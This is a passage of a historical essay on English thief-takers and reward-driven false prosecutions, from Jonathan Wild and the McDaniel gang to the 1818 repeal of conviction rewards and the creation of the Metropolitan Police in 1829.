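Officials badly wanted convictions. Soldiers came home from the War of the Spanish Succession in 1713, and the number of indictments tried at the Old Bailey rose by almost half between 1712 and 1714. The government had few officers to look for robbers. Wild knew where the robbers drank, and he broke up several gangs. In January 1724 he felt secure enough to ask for the freedom of the City, a civic honour, for his services.

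The size of those services is uncertain. Printed trial reports show him testifying in forty Old Bailey cases between 1716 and 1724, which is a minimum, since he could prepare a case without appearing in it. The historian Gerald Howson credited him with bringing 101 criminals to justice. Clayton and Shoemaker put the number of prosecutions at "as many as" 150, but London Lives gives 150 as the number of people Wild and his assistant Quilt Arnold reputedly arrested between them. *Lives* repeats a rumour that Wild had sent 120 people to the gallows, but says it may be exaggerated. If Howson's count is roughly right, the rumoured figure is too high, because juries acquitted some defendants and the Crown pardoned some convicts. A reasonable guess is about a hundred prosecutions over a decade.

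Juries generally believed him. They convicted 82 per cent of the defendants he testified against, compared with 63 per cent of defendants overall, and acquitted all six for whom he spoke. Because he knew the thieves and could choose his cases, he would have done better than average even if he always told the truth. Arranging false evidence, as his accusers alleged in 1725, would also have helped him win, so whether he did so cannot be inferred from the conviction rate.

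London did not depend on Wild for every conviction. A few years after his death, most people who shared in rewards were still ordinary victims and witnesses who did so only once. He was harder to replace in cases against organised gangs, where a prosecutor needed somebody who knew the members and could persuade one to testify against the others.

Some officials may have had a financial interest too. London Lives mentions an allegation that Salathiel Lovell, Recorder until 1708, had encouraged earlier thief-takers and profited from their work. Victims also wanted Wild in business. History Today's *Execution of the Thief-Taker General* quotes the British Journal's complaint in February 1725 that when anything went missing "the first course we steer is directly to the office of Mr Jonathan Wild".

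### The lace case

That same month the high constable of Holborn arrested Wild for helping one of his men, Roger Johnson, escape from a constable. To keep him in jail, the authorities produced eleven sworn allegations, accusing him of running a "corporation of thieves" with a gang for each district, employing returned convicts, keeping warehouses of stolen goods and procuring false evidence for rewards. Many later portraits of Wild resemble this list of accusations, but the jury convicted him of something much narrower.

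*Lives* gives the testimony of Catherine Statham, a lace-seller, under the mistaken name of Stephens. On 22 January two customers left her shop without buying anything, and she then noticed that a box of lace worth £50 was missing. She advertised a reward of fifteen guineas and went to Wild, who told her to wait. On 10 March he sent word from his cell in Newgate that she should bring ten guineas. He sent for a porter and told her to give the porter the money, and the porter came back with all the lace except one piece. When she asked Wild what she owed him, he said he wanted only her prayers.

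The jury convicted him under the 1718 clause. He had refused a fee, as usual, but he had arranged the payment in front of the witness and had not prosecuted the thieves. Stealing this much from a shop was a capital crime, so he faced death for helping to return the lace.

Wild asked for mercy in return for the criminals he had caught, and told the court, largely correctly, that his actions "were esteemed meritorious by the government". Thomson, who had promoted the clause, passed sentence and told him that the law existed to stop anyone becoming a "broker for felony". It is still unclear why the authorities turned on him when they did. Lord Townshend, the Secretary of State, ordered officials to manage the case, so this time the prosecution did not depend on whether a satisfied customer was willing to pursue it.

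Wild was hanged at Tyburn on 24 May 1725, after a crowd pelted him with stones on the way there. The government kept paying other men rewards for convictions, including £1,300 in December 1730 alone. More than a dozen thief-takers seem to have worked in London between 1730 and 1733, and many of them were constables.

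## John Waller and the McDaniel gang, who framed men for rewards

Jonathan Wild charged owners for the return of their stolen goods and collected rewards for turning in thieves, and most of the people he turned in really had stolen something. But because the state paid for convictions, a man could also earn a reward by staging a crime or inventing a charge, a practice known as thief-making. The two best-documented thief-makers after Wild are John Waller, who between 1730 and 1732 accused a series of innocent men of robbing him, and a gang led by Stephen McDaniel, which a Kent constable exposed in 1754.

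### Waller's robbers

Highway robbery was a convenient crime to invent because the only evidence might be a man's oath that somebody had stopped him and taken his coat, whereas a burglary left a broken door. A highway robbery case in London in 1730 also usually brought a reward of £140.

Waller accused James Dalton, a well-known street robber who had once testified against other criminals. Dalton had just been sentenced to prison for trying to rob a physician. He admitted to crimes that deserved hanging but denied the one Waller accused him of. According to the trial record quoted in Executed Today's *1732 Edward Dalton brotherly hate* (2019), he called Waller "a common Affidavit Man", meaning someone who regularly gave sworn statements, and said that Waller had himself only recently left Newgate. The jury believed Waller. Dalton was hanged at Tyburn in May 1730, according to Executed Today's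 *1730 James Dalton* (2011).

The London Dead (2015), a history blog, reports that Waller supposedly received £80 for his evidence. That would have covered two years' expenses for an artisan family, and was more than the £50 the constable earned in the Richard Smith case later that year. The figure is unconfirmed but not absurd, since judges paid people roughly according to their effort and Waller was both the victim and the main witness.

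He then accused John Wells and Charles Ditcher of attacking him on the highway and stealing his coat. Newspapers reported that two more people were in Newgate on a charge of picking his pocket. By then magistrates had begun to wonder how one man could be the victim of so many crimes. When Waller went before a justice on 28 January 1732 to accuse John Edlin and another man of highway robbery, he gave his name as John Trevor. According to The London Dead, Waller had in fact robbed Edlin.

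A jury convicted Waller of trying to deprive Edlin of "his good Name, his Life, his Goods, and Chattels" by a false accusation. His sentence included standing in the pillory at Seven Dials, where a crowd could throw things at him. After two or three minutes, James Dalton's brother Edward and a man named Griffith pulled him out, stripped him, and beat and stamped on him for more than a quarter of an hour. Waller died, and Edward Dalton and Griffith were hanged for it on 9 October 1732.

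A hostile pamphlet of 1732 describes Waller's London cases, and Clayton and Shoemaker traced most of them in the published reports of Old Bailey trials. Juries acquitted several of the men he accused. They convicted a few others, but judges doubted his evidence and reprieved all but one of those convicted. The exception appears to be Dalton, who really was a robber and so would have been the easiest defendant for a jury to believe guilty.

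### The staged robbery at Deptford

Waller worked alone, so he had to play the victim every time. McDaniel and his partners could take turns.

They were also experienced thief-takers, and some of their work may have been honest. John Berry was already catching robbers in 1733. He told the Old Bailey that he had seen George Sutton and three others going into Marylebone Fields one Sunday evening, and guessed from their reputations that they were up to mischief. Within the hour he heard of a robbery there. The next day he found the victim and asked whether he could recognise the robbers. The victim said he believed at least one of the Sutton brothers had been among them. In 1734 another robbery victim crossed London to ask for Berry's advice. McDaniel apparently worked for Henry Fielding, the Bow Street magistrate, until Fielding dismissed him in 1751. According to London Lives, a thief-making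 scandal had already touched both Berry and McDaniel in 1747 without ending either man's career.

The scheme that ruined them is set out in a newspaper report of 1756, which the blogger carolineld (2011), in *From the archives*, reprints. It went as follows:

1. McDaniel, Berry, James Egan and James Salmon agreed to induce two "young lads", Peter Kelly and John Ellis, to commit a highway robbery.
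2. Salmon played the victim. In July 1754 Kelly and Ellis robbed him in the parish of Deptford, a few miles from London, without knowing that he was in on the plan.
3. The gang had the two arrested and gave evidence against them at the next Kent assizes, the periodic court for serious crimes, at Maidstone. Kelly and Ellis were sentenced to death.
4. The gang then stood to collect the statutory reward for both men, and a further reward that the people of Deptford offered for catching anyone who robbed there.

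The statutory part of the reward came to £80. Friedman mentions an unnamed entrapment case in which the prosecutors stood to gain a total of £120, which would match this case if the parish was offering £20 a head. Split evenly among four men, £120 would have been £30 each, or about nine months of an artisan family's expenses.

Joseph Cox, the high constable of the Blackheath district of Kent, uncovered the plot in time to save Kelly and Ellis, and arrested all four conspirators at the assizes in August 1754. He later exposed several of their other frauds.

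One of these had already led to a man's hanging. In early 1754 Mary Jones swore that a porter named Joshua Kidden had robbed her on the highway. *The lives of Stephen M'daniel, John Berry, James Egan*, a pamphlet of 1755, lists McDaniel, Berry and a man called Blee among the witnesses against him. Kidden insisted to the end that he was innocent, and he convinced his friends and the Ordinary of Newgate, the prison's chaplain. He was hanged on Monday 4 February 1754, while the crowd threw snowballs. (The catalogued title page of Cox's narrative gives the year as 1756, which must be a mistake, because the pamphlet of 1755 already describes the hanging.) By then the Crown's extra £100 had lapsed, so the reward for Kidden's conviction was £40. If Jones and the three men shared it equally, each received £10.

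Kidden had done nothing, whereas Kelly and Ellis had agreed to rob a man and believed they had done so. Friedman suggests that entrapping people like Kelly and Ellis might even reduce crime, by making criminals less willing to trust each other. It might, if the news reached experienced robbers and frightened them. But a gang looking for two people to entrap would do best to pick novices who had never heard of the trick, and some of them might otherwise have robbed nobody.

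### Why the gang escaped hanging

The courts had trouble deciding what crime the gang had committed at Deptford. Cox reports on his title page that the four were found guilty of everything alleged against them, but that the case was so "singular" that the court left the sentence to the judges. This was probably in 1755, since the 1755 pamphlet already advertises the evidence on which they were convicted. In February 1756, an Old Bailey jury convicted all four of conspiracy.

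The difficulty was probably that robbery means taking property from someone by force or fear, and Salmon had arranged the whole thing. If there had been no real robbery, McDaniel and the others could not be accessories to one. By that reasoning, Kelly and Ellis should not have been condemned for it either. A charge of conspiracy avoided this problem, but conspiracy was a misdemeanour and did not carry the death penalty. The court sentenced the four men to stand in the pillory twice each and to find security for three years' good behaviour.

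Kidden's death allowed a more serious charge. In June 1756 a jury convicted McDaniel, Berry and Mary Jones of murdering him through the false accusation, and the court sentenced them to death, but the sentence was never carried out. London Lives suggests that officials may have doubted that "murder by perjury" was a valid offence in law, or feared what the three would reveal about magistrates and officers who had colluded with them.

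The second explanation is the historian Ruth Paley's. She argues that the authorities tolerated thief-takers for so long because moving against them risked exposing corruption throughout London's criminal courts. As evidence that officials were nervous, London Lives notes that the keeper of Newgate and one of the sheriffs heavily protected McDaniel and Berry in the pillory. This is weak evidence, because a crowd had beaten Waller to death in the pillory for the same kind of crime, and even a sheriff with nothing to hide would have wanted to prevent another killing.

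The pillory was McDaniel and Berry's punishment for Deptford, although London Lives treats it as a substitute for the death sentence. According to the newspaper report, they stood in the pillory a week after the conspiracy trial and were due there again on 2 April, well before the murder trial in June. They seem to have escaped any comparable punishment for Kidden's death.

### What distrust could do

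A false accuser had to persuade a jury, and jurors knew about the rewards. Friedman writes that jurors discounted the testimony of witnesses who expected a share. In 1751 a defendant in Surrey told his jury that his accusers were thief-takers who swore for "blood-money". Clayton and Shoemaker found no earlier use of the phrase in print.

This distrust worked fairly well against Waller. Most of the men he accused survived, because a jury acquitted them or a judge stepped in. But a reprieve didn't necessarily punish the accuser. The state owed the reward once the jury convicted, whether or not the convict was hanged. Unless the judge refused to certify the claim, Waller could have been paid for a man the judge thought innocent.

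It worked less well against a gang. Jurors could grow suspicious of a man who kept being robbed, but Salmon and Jones could each appear as an ordinary victim, with the others in supporting roles. The gang could also go where nobody knew them. In July 1750 McDaniel accused Thomas Duncombe and Edward Brusby of highway robbery, and an Old Bailey jury acquitted both, as London Lives records. In the following years the gang seems to have taken most of its cases outside London, though Kidden, who died at Tyburn, was an exception. The acquittals would have given McDaniel a good reason to look for juries that had never seen him, though they do not prove that he was lying in 1750.

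The distrust was not constant either. Paley finds that during the panic over robbery that followed the war in 1748, London courts received thief-takers' evidence with "extraordinary credulity". The Crown issued its proclamations in response to the same fears. Jurors' distrust was therefore an unreliable safeguard, because it was weakest when the Crown was most likely to be offering the extra £100.

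The McDaniel scandal could also help the guilty, because it gave defendants an easy line of attack on anyone who resembled a thief-taker. William Page, whom John Fielding had pursued, told an Old Bailey jury in 1758 that the chief witness had a long connection with Fielding and would have sworn against anybody to save his own life. The jury acquitted him. Paul Lewis, on trial for robbery in 1762, called the constable a "thief-catcher" and was also acquitted. London Lives describes both men as highwaymen. If that is right, past false accusations helped real robbers go free.

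### Lawyers for the defence

In the 1720s a prisoner on trial for robbery normally had to question his accuser himself. He was often frightened and poor, and might have learned the details of the evidence only when he heard it in court. Judges began to let defence lawyers question witnesses in the 1730s. Clayton and Shoemaker summarise the legal historian John Langbein as arguing that thief-takers were part of the reason, because judges who saw them testify became willing to let somebody cross-examine them properly. London Lives gives a second reason, that the government was paying more lawyers to prosecute, which left prisoners at a greater disadvantage.

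The two explanations are compatible, and the timing fits Langbein's, since Waller's cases came just before or during the change. But lawyers had long appeared in other kinds of trial, so the timing alone cannot show how much the thief-takers contributed to the change.

A lawyer could ask a witness how much he would get if the defendant was convicted, how many others he had accused, and whether he had met the other witnesses before. These questions mattered most in a false case. If the witnesses had rehearsed a story together, the lawyer could press each of them on details they had not thought to agree on.

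For decades after the 1730s, however, most prisoners at the Old Bailey still had no defence lawyer. They generally had to pay for one, and a porter like Kidden was among those least able to afford it. Twenty years after judges began admitting defence counsel, the McDaniel gang could still win capital convictions in both London and Kent.

London Lives credits defence lawyers, stricter rules of evidence and John Fielding's work at Bow Street with curbing the worst abuses in the second half of the eighteenth century, although thief-making scandals still came to light occasionally. By the 1780s a barrister like William Garrow could build a defence around the reward. The lawyers' contribution is hard to separate from Fielding's because both grew over the same years.

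### A smaller reward

The third safeguard was to offer less money. The Crown let its £100 reward lapse in June 1752, two years before Cox caught the gang, so the scandal cannot have been the reason.

The change cut the usual payment for a London highway robber from £140 to £40, and trials for highway robbery fell afterwards. Some of the prosecutions that no longer happened may have been false. But the panic over returning soldiers was also fading, and a smaller reward would have discouraged honest prosecutors too, so the fall is weak evidence of how many innocent men the change saved.

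Lowering the reward to forty pounds did not save Kidden. That was still enough for people willing to see an innocent man hang, and parishes could add to it, as Deptford did. The lower sum may have deterred people with stronger scruples or a greater fear of being caught. To remove the motive altogether, the state would have had to stop paying for convictions, which it did only in 1818.

Cox caught the McDaniel gang by investigating the accusers after a jury had believed them, which he could do because Kelly and Ellis were still alive. None of the three safeguards had caught the gang. In Kidden's case, the Ordinary believed that the jury had condemned the wrong man, but nobody established the fraud before the hanging.

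### How common was it?

Paley believes that corruption was endemic among London's mid-century thief-takers. She identifies 34 of them between 1745 and 1754, and regards 12 as leading figures. In her account, they used perjury, blackmail and violence to make money and persecute their enemies, and turned the law into "a sophisticated offensive weapon". She thinks that Henry Fielding and the whole legal establishment must have known about it.

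Clayton and Shoemaker, however, see little evidence of widespread corruption apart from the Wild and McDaniel scandals. They consider Waller clearly corrupt, but say that he acted alone and that many judges and jurors distrusted him. J. M. Beattie found only one possible case of corruption among thief-takers in the City in the early 1730s, an entrapment in 1732. Clayton and Shoemaker accept that some thief-takers of the 1740s were clearly corrupt, but say that nobody can estimate how many.

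This disagreement may arise partly because the two studies cover different periods. Beattie's covers the early 1730s, and Paley's covers the decade from 1745, when there were more experienced thief-takers and a long panic over crime. Thief-taking could have been fairly honest in the earlier period and corrupt in the later one.

The larger problem is that a successful fraud left the same records as an honest prosecution. In both, a victim swore to a robbery, other witnesses supported him, the jury convicted and the Treasury paid. The prisoner often protested that his accusers were lying for the reward, but a guilty man had reason to say that too. Berry's account of the Sunday evening in Marylebone Fields could describe an alert thief-taker who knew the local robbers, or a man who had picked out his suspects in advance and then went to find a victim who would name them. The printed trial reports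 are usually abridged and do not give enough detail to tell which.

Historians know mostly about the frauds that failed. Waller used his own name too often, and the McDaniel gang ran into an unusually persistent constable. Few officials were looking for such frauds, so others could have gone undetected. The shortage of scandals is therefore only weak evidence that thief-takers were honest.

Cox's findings somewhat support Paley, because once he investigated one fraud he quickly found others. But he was investigating men he already knew to be corrupt, so their record is not a reliable guide to the other thirty or so on Paley's list. Nobody reinvestigated a random selection of convictions while the witnesses were still alive, which a fair test would have required.

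The reward lists at least put a limit on how far the known thief-takers could have corrupted the courts. They and the Bow Street men shared in 5 of the 11 rewards listed for 1749–51, so even if they had all lied every time, the other six rewards came from cases in which none of them was paid.

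## The Bow Street runners and the end of rewards

Some of the thief-takers who collected rewards around 1750 worked for a magistrate, Henry Fielding. He moved into a house in Bow Street, Covent Garden, in December 1748 and took his oath as a justice soon afterwards. According to London Lives, in 1749–50 he organised a group of constables, former constables, prison officers and thief-takers he could send after robbers. He paid them a retainer, and they also kept any rewards they earned. Londoners later called them the Bow Street runners.

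Runners brought suspects to Fielding, who examined them and put the prosecution's evidence in order before trial. Fielding could also get rid of a man he distrusted, as he did with Stephen McDaniel in 1751. But McDaniel did not need a magistrate's permission to collect a reward, and he went on framing people until 1754. London Lives concludes that the Bow Street men seem to have pushed corrupt thief-takers out of Westminster, but that such men flourished elsewhere in London throughout the 1750s.

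A supervising magistrate who was sure of a suspect's guilt could do much the same damage as a thief-taker who wanted £40. In 1753 Elizabeth Canning claimed that kidnappers had held her for four weeks. According to London Lives, Fielding coerced a witness, Virtue Hall, into supporting the story, and a jury convicted two women of robbery. Hall later withdrew her evidence, the authorities overturned the verdict, and another jury convicted Canning of perjury.

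### A retainer of £20 a year

Fielding kept his men's names secret, partly because Londoners hated thief-takers, so no complete list of them exists. Clayton and Shoemaker compared the reward records of 1749–51 with the ten runners whom the historian J. M. Beattie identified in the 1750s. Only two of the ten appear in the records, but at least five other recipients had links to Fielding. Runners and other thief-takers made up almost a fifth of the recipients but were involved in almost half of the London rewards. They were also 18 of the 20 men who appeared in more than one court session. This suggests that Fielding had mostly brought existing thief-takers under his management.

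By 1754 he had six regular men. Their retainer was about £20 a year, half of what an artisan family spent, according to a London Review of Books review (2012) of Beattie's history of the runners. The constable in the Richard Smith case had received £15 from the £40 statutory reward alone, so two such cases a year would have been worth more than the retainer. Victims could also pay a runner to investigate a crime or give evidence.

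In 1754 Fielding asked the government to limit rewards to people who had taken part in the arrest. Much of the money went to victims and ordinary witnesses, so the change would have moved much of it to his men. Two runners who split a £40 reward would each have made as much from one conviction as from a year's retainer. The Attorney General refused, writing that judges had always read the statutes "with liberality" and that the person who discovered the offender, the one who caught him and the one who prosecuted him each deserved a share.

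It is hard to say whether Fielding's plan would have made trials more honest. Many witnesses would have lost their financial interest in the verdict, so juries could have trusted them more. But the runners' interest would have grown, and they were the witnesses most practiced at winning cases. Victims would also have had less reason to prosecute.

Fielding did not favour every reward. London Lives credits him with persuading the Privy Council to stop offering the Crown's extra £100 in 1752, and from 1753 the government gave him £200 a year towards the cost of his force. This grant was less than a tenth of what the £100 rewards had cost each year. Six retainers would have taken £120 of it, and the rest had to cover clerks, expenses and newspaper advertisements. Fielding could not have paid his men enough to live on without rewards, even if he had wanted to.

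### John Fielding's books

Fielding's half-brother John, who had been blind since he was nineteen, took over the office in January 1754 and ran it until 1780. He got the government to raise the grant to £400 in the late 1750s and £600 by 1765, partly by overspending. He used some of the money for patrols on foot and horseback, but he could seldom afford many.

John Fielding's clerks kept records of a kind that no thief-taker had faced before. The *London Review of Books* describes one book of robberies reported to the office, and others listing pawnbrokers, suspicious persons and people tried at the Old Bailey. Another recorded stolen watches by their makers' numbers and engraved names. Jonathan Wild could sell protection because magistrates had no list of the thieves he left alone. A magistrate with Fielding's books could in principle notice that a runner never seemed to catch anyone for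 a particular string of robberies, or that a stolen watch had gone back to its owner without an arrest.

Fielding used the books to find suspects, but it is unclear whether he also used them to check on his own men. The runners went after people on the lists who seemed to fit a victim's description, including some who had been charged before and escaped conviction. This would have caught some guilty people whom juries had let go. But an innocent person who had once been suspected was likely to be suspected again, and the arresting officer could still earn a reward.

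Bow Street also asked victims to leave arrests to the runners. London Lives interprets this partly as an attempt to stop thieves from making private deals with the people who caught them. The policy would have helped reduce missed violations, provided the runners refused such deals.

From 1763 other London justices copied the arrangement, but without the retainer, in what they called rotation offices. According to Clayton and Shoemaker, the thief-takers attached to these offices had no pay except rewards. They therefore had even more reason than the Bow Street runners to want a conviction. The runner whom a judge accused of straining his evidence in the 1780s came from a rotation office, but that is only one case, and nobody has shown that these men were less honest than the ones at Bow Street.

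Juries seem to have believed the Bow Street men. By Beattie's calculation, 79 per cent of prosecutions in which a runner gave evidence between 1770 and 1790 ended in conviction, compared with 59 per cent of the others. The *London Review of Books* suggests this may reflect a reputation for honesty, though Wild was dishonest and his conviction rate had also been unusually high.

### "Blood money"

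For most of the century the press said little about the rewards except when somebody exposed a thief-making gang. This changed in the 1780s, when the state paid more rewards and hanged more people than before. In London it paid 287 rewards for highway robbery, burglary and housebreaking in 1780–84, more than in 1727–31 and 1748–52 combined.

In 1782 a newspaper writer who called himself Junius Americanus listed the people who lived on "blood money". Besides thief-takers, he named jailers, hired constables and the runners of "trading justices", magistrates who used their office to make money from fees. Three years later Francis Grose put the phrase "blood money" in his dictionary of slang. He wrote that the business of thief-takers was "to furnish subjects for a handsome execution, at the end of every sessions". *The Times* complained in 1789 that the prospect of a reward "makes some men look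 rather too sharp in criminal prosecutions".

William Garrow made the same charge in his taunts at the Old Bailey, and it worked against runners as well as independent thief-takers, because a runner could still be asked what he would earn even though he had a magistrate's backing.

Clayton and Shoemaker argue that rewards increased the number of hangings, and that disgust at this helped turn the public against capital punishment. Outside London, the same three offences accounted for 225 of 399 executions in 1780–84. Eight of the ten counties with the most executions per head were also among the top ten for rewards per head.

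The county comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. A full conviction brought both a reward and a death sentence, so a county that convicted many burglars would tend to rank high on both lists even if the money had never influenced a witness. The public connected rewards with hanging because the two usually followed from the same verdict.

From 1788 the government used pardons to cut executions sharply. London never again hanged even half as many people in a year as it had in 1785. Public disgust was probably part of the reason, but the government had also just begun transporting convicts to Australia, so it again had somewhere to send them.

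### Constables on a salary

The Middlesex Justices Act 1792 created seven police offices across London on the Bow Street model, with constables who drew a weekly wage. The wage was too low to replace private rewards. Radzinowicz gives it as 12 shillings a week, or about £31 a year, too little to keep an artisan family. Parliament raised it in stages, reaching a guinea a week, or just under £55 a year, in 1811.

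People who ran the police offices called the salary a retaining fee and expected officers to earn the rest of their income. Officers could claim any reward offered by statute, by proclamation or by a private person. Witnesses before parliamentary committees guessed that an officer made between £70 and £100 a year on top of his salary. If they were right, most of an officer's income in 1816 still came from particular jobs, although conviction rewards were only one source, along with fines, fees for serving warrants and allowances for attending court.

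Many magistrates approved of this system. L. B. Allen, who sat at the Union Hall police office, wrote in 1821 that "nothing is well done that is not paid for specifically". He thought it unfair to make an officer search night after night for a dangerous ruffian and then tell him that he had only done his duty. Edwin Chadwick, a writer on police reform, argued in 1829 that officers' financial interests were the only motive a government could rely on.

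Allen's argument supports paying officers for hard or dangerous work, but not making their pay depend on the verdict. An office could pay by the night, as several did for patrols. That had its own problems, since officers outside London charged for journeys they had never made. Some Bow Street patrolmen also declined to arrest a man where he would be tried at the Old Bailey, because they hoped to catch him later in a county with better allowances. Still, overcharging the public did less harm than exaggerating evidence, which could lead to a prisoner's execution.

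In 1816 the magistrates at the Hatton Garden office tried to weaken the incentive by ordering their constables to pool all rewards and share them equally. The constables soon quarrelled over a £20 reward that the senior officer refused to put in because he had received it before the scheme began. The magistrates then dropped the plan. Pooling would have reduced what any one officer gained from a conviction, but it would also have given every officer a stake in every case.

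### What officers told Parliament

In 1816, a House of Commons committee took evidence on London's police. John Townsend, a runner since the early 1780s, warned that officers were "dangerous creatures" because "profit, is in the scale". John Shelton, an Old Bailey clerk with more than thirty years' experience, thought rewards probably warped the minds of witnesses.

Townsend wanted officers to live on salaries alone. He and another officer, J. N. Lavender, suggested £100 to £120 a year, about double what most constables earned. Abolishing conviction rewards would have cost Townsend little. He had a separate allowance of £200 a year for attending the royal family, and in one quarter of 1817 Bow Street paid him £96 12s. 6d. for extra services and expenses. Newspapers reported after his death that he had left £25,000, probably made largely from private work for aristocrats. His warning deserves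 some weight because he had spent more than three decades watching officers give evidence and was criticising his own profession.

The committee presented its report on 1 July 1816, according to Hansard. Less than three months later, two sets of trials gave it a much better example.

### George Vaughan's burglars

On 21 September 1816 George Vaughan, a police officer, went on trial at the Middlesex sessions with Robert Mackey and George Brown for arranging a burglary to collect the rewards for it. Friedman notes that one of the officers in the scandal was a Bow Street runner. This was presumably Vaughan, though Ex-Classics' *Convicted of a Conspiracy* calls him only a police officer.

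The main witness was William Drake, a former acting lieutenant in the navy. He testified that Mackey had introduced him to Vaughan, who proposed that Drake find men to rob a house in Gray's Inn Lane. Drake recruited them and took them there at about eleven at night, but a watchman was in the way and they gave up.

The group then chose the house of a Mrs M'Donald in Hoxton. Vaughan supplied the money, skeleton keys and a crowbar. Brown kept Mrs M'Donald away from home while Drake led five recruits, including a thirteen-year-old boy named William Wood, to the house. Vaughan and Mackey then arrived and arrested the five.

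The reward was £40 for each burglar, so convicting all five would have brought in £200. A constable on a guinea a week would have taken more than three and a half years to earn that. Vaughan had promised Drake part of the money, and an equal split among the four organisers would have given each £50.

Drake was a poor witness. In a note reprinted by Ex-Classics, the publisher William Hone accused him of forging a recommendation from the politician Richard Brinsley Sheridan and lying about his war record. But Mackey confessed fully and other witnesses supported the story, so the case did not depend on Drake's word. The court sentenced Vaughan, Mackey and Brown to five years in prison. Two days later, a jury convicted Vaughan of helping John Donnelly burgle another house in December 1815.

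A second group had gone into counterfeiting, where the state also paid £40 for each person convicted. *Thomas Brock, John Pelham, And Michael Power*, an account of their trial, describes how they hired two labourers, Quin and Riorton, from a corner of Cheapside where poor Irishmen waited for work, and made them swear an oath of secrecy. A third man, Connolly, joined them later. The labourers cut brass into shillings in a hired room, with tools the gang supplied. Connolly remarked in Irish that the job would hang them all. When everything was ready, the gang informed the authorities. Officers seized the labourers, and a jury convicted them.

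The Lord Mayor, Matthew Wood, had become suspicious while listening to the prosecution witnesses. He had the Irish convicts confront their accusers, but the convicts refused to speak because of their oath. A priest eventually persuaded them that an unlawful oath did not bind them. The courts then convicted Brock, Pelham and Power, who were transported, and the Crown pardoned the Irishmen. Public donations paid for the Irishmen to go home and buy small farms.

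As in the McDaniel case, the innocent men survived because somebody investigated their accusers before the hanging. Brock and his partners do not seem to have been police officers, so their case shows only that the old fraud still worked. Vaughan, however, held a police post and could still earn £40 for each burglar convicted. Supervision helped to catch him, since Ex-Classics credits the Bow Street magistrates with tracing the crimes, but it had not stopped him from organising at least two burglaries. After almost seventy years of retainers, salaries and magistrates' oversight, an officer could still make several months' pay by getting an innocent or foolish person convicted.

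A much higher salary might have helped by attracting better men and giving them more to lose. No police office tried that while the state was paying for convictions, so there is no English evidence on whether it would have worked. It is also unclear from the trials how common such schemes were. W Hone's *The whole four trials of the thief takers* (1816) names eight convicted men, a small number beside the hundreds of rewards that the state paid every year. Its title shows that a London publisher still thought "thief takers" the right name for a group that included a police officer.

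### The repeal of 1818

Henry Grey Bennet, who had chaired the police committee, presented a further report on the rewards in 1817. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that every witness had favoured abolishing them, and that there had been three trials in the past year for conspiracies to obtain convictions for the reward money. When he moved for repeal in March 1818, he said that two more men in Newgate, Kelly and Spicer, were suspected victims of similar conspiracies, and that their execution had been suspended.

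Bennet also cited older cases, saying that McDaniel had admitted to supplying the evidence that convicted seventy people and that about twenty more had fallen victim to similar plots in 1772. These figures are unreliable as a count because Bennet gave them sixty and forty-six years after the events, while arguing for repeal. His argument did not depend on them, since the recent cases were enough to support it.

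Bennet proposed replacing the rewards with payment of the prosecutor's and witnesses' expenses in every felony case, at the judge's discretion and "whether a conviction did or did not take place". The state would still pay £40 to the heirs of anyone killed pursuing a highwayman. It would also keep the Tyburn ticket, a saleable exemption from parish office that still depended on a conviction, so a small part of the old incentive would survive. Parliament repealed the £40 rewards that year.

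Paying expenses regardless of the verdict removed the reason to lie to a trial jury but left a reason to bring weak cases. Courts were already paying officers for attending trials, and Benjamin Linsey, a constable, told the committee in 1818 that some officers stretched their evidence just far enough to get an indictment past the grand jury. That secured their expenses, and they did not care what happened next. He said they discussed it as openly as a tradesman discusses his business. Friedman also mentions nineteenth-century allegations that lawyers overcharged the courts for prosecutions and passed some of the money to the police.

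An innocent person could still spend months in jail waiting for a trial that an officer had started for the sake of his allowance. But at the Old Bailey the officer received about three shillings a day whether or not the defendant was convicted, and he had little to gain from a hanging.

Officers could also still accept rewards from private people, sometimes as much as £500, and take a share of offenders' fines. The committee had recommended a salary of 31 shillings a week, but a rise in 1821 brought it only to 25 shillings, or £65 a year. Townsend had thought £100 a year necessary to keep officers honest.

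## The Metropolitan Police of 1829 and what brought it about

In the 1820s London still had no single police force. Parishes ran the night watch, the City had its Marshal and patrols, and the magistrates at Bow Street and the newer police offices each employed their own officers. In 1828 the Home Secretary, Robert Peel, got Parliament to appoint a committee on crime and policing in the capital. *The Metropolitan Police Act, 1829* (Gash, 1973) describes the committee's July report as the first official recommendation of radical reform. The committee wanted to merge the regular forces outside the City under one central office, and a bill based on its report became law on 19 June 1829.

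### What Parliament created and what it left alone

Under the *Metropolitan Police Act 1829*, the government set up a police office that answered to the Home Secretary. Two justices, soon known as Commissioners, ran it on salaries of up to £800 a year. The first were Charles Rowan, a former army officer, and Richard Mayne, a young barrister. They planned a force of more than a thousand uniformed men armed only with truncheons.

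The new policemen took an oath as constables to keep the peace, prevent robberies and other felonies, and arrest offenders. They could stop anyone loitering between sunset and eight in the morning who had no satisfactory explanation. They were supposed to prevent robberies by walking the streets, whereas thief-takers had started work after a robbery took place.

The Commissioners could dismiss a man at any time for neglecting his duty, and he then lost his powers as a constable. Parliament evidently expected some neglect, because it set a fine of up to £5 for any publican who knowingly let a policeman stay in his pub during duty hours. The Home Secretary fixed the men's wages, and much of the money came from a local property rate of up to 8d. in the pound.

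The new force covered Westminster and the surrounding parishes of Middlesex, Surrey and Kent, but not the City of London or the rest of England. An Act of 1839 allowed county justices to set up police forces, and the County and Borough Police Act of 1856 required every county and borough to maintain one (Koyama 2012, *Prosecution Associations in Industrial Revolution England*).

Private prosecution continued too. In 1836 victims brought roughly 80 per cent of the cases at the Staffordshire and Worcestershire quarter sessions, the county courts that met four times a year. Attempts to create public prosecutors failed in 1855 and 1871, according to Friedman. The Director of Public Prosecutions, an office created in 1879, had limited duties. The London police prosecuted murder and rape from the start but took on lesser crimes only in the 1870s and 1880s. By the end of the century most prosecutions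 were still private in name, but policemen usually brought them.

### The thief-takers' part in it

The thief-takers' abuses arguably helped produce the new police. Clayton and Shoemaker note that by the end of the eighteenth century reformers were calling for a central police force and public prosecutors. One of them, the London magistrate Patrick Colquhoun, argued in a 1796 treatise that a public prosecutor working with professional police would make it much harder to compound a felony or procure false witnesses, the methods Jonathan Wild and the McDaniel gang had used to make money.

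The problem was also recent, since George Vaughan, the officer who staged burglaries for the reward, had gone to prison only thirteen years before the Act. Friedman adds that juries in the early nineteenth century distrusted police witnesses, as they had distrusted thief-takers, because they suspected them of hoping for a reward. Jurors might have been more willing to believe a constable on a fixed wage.

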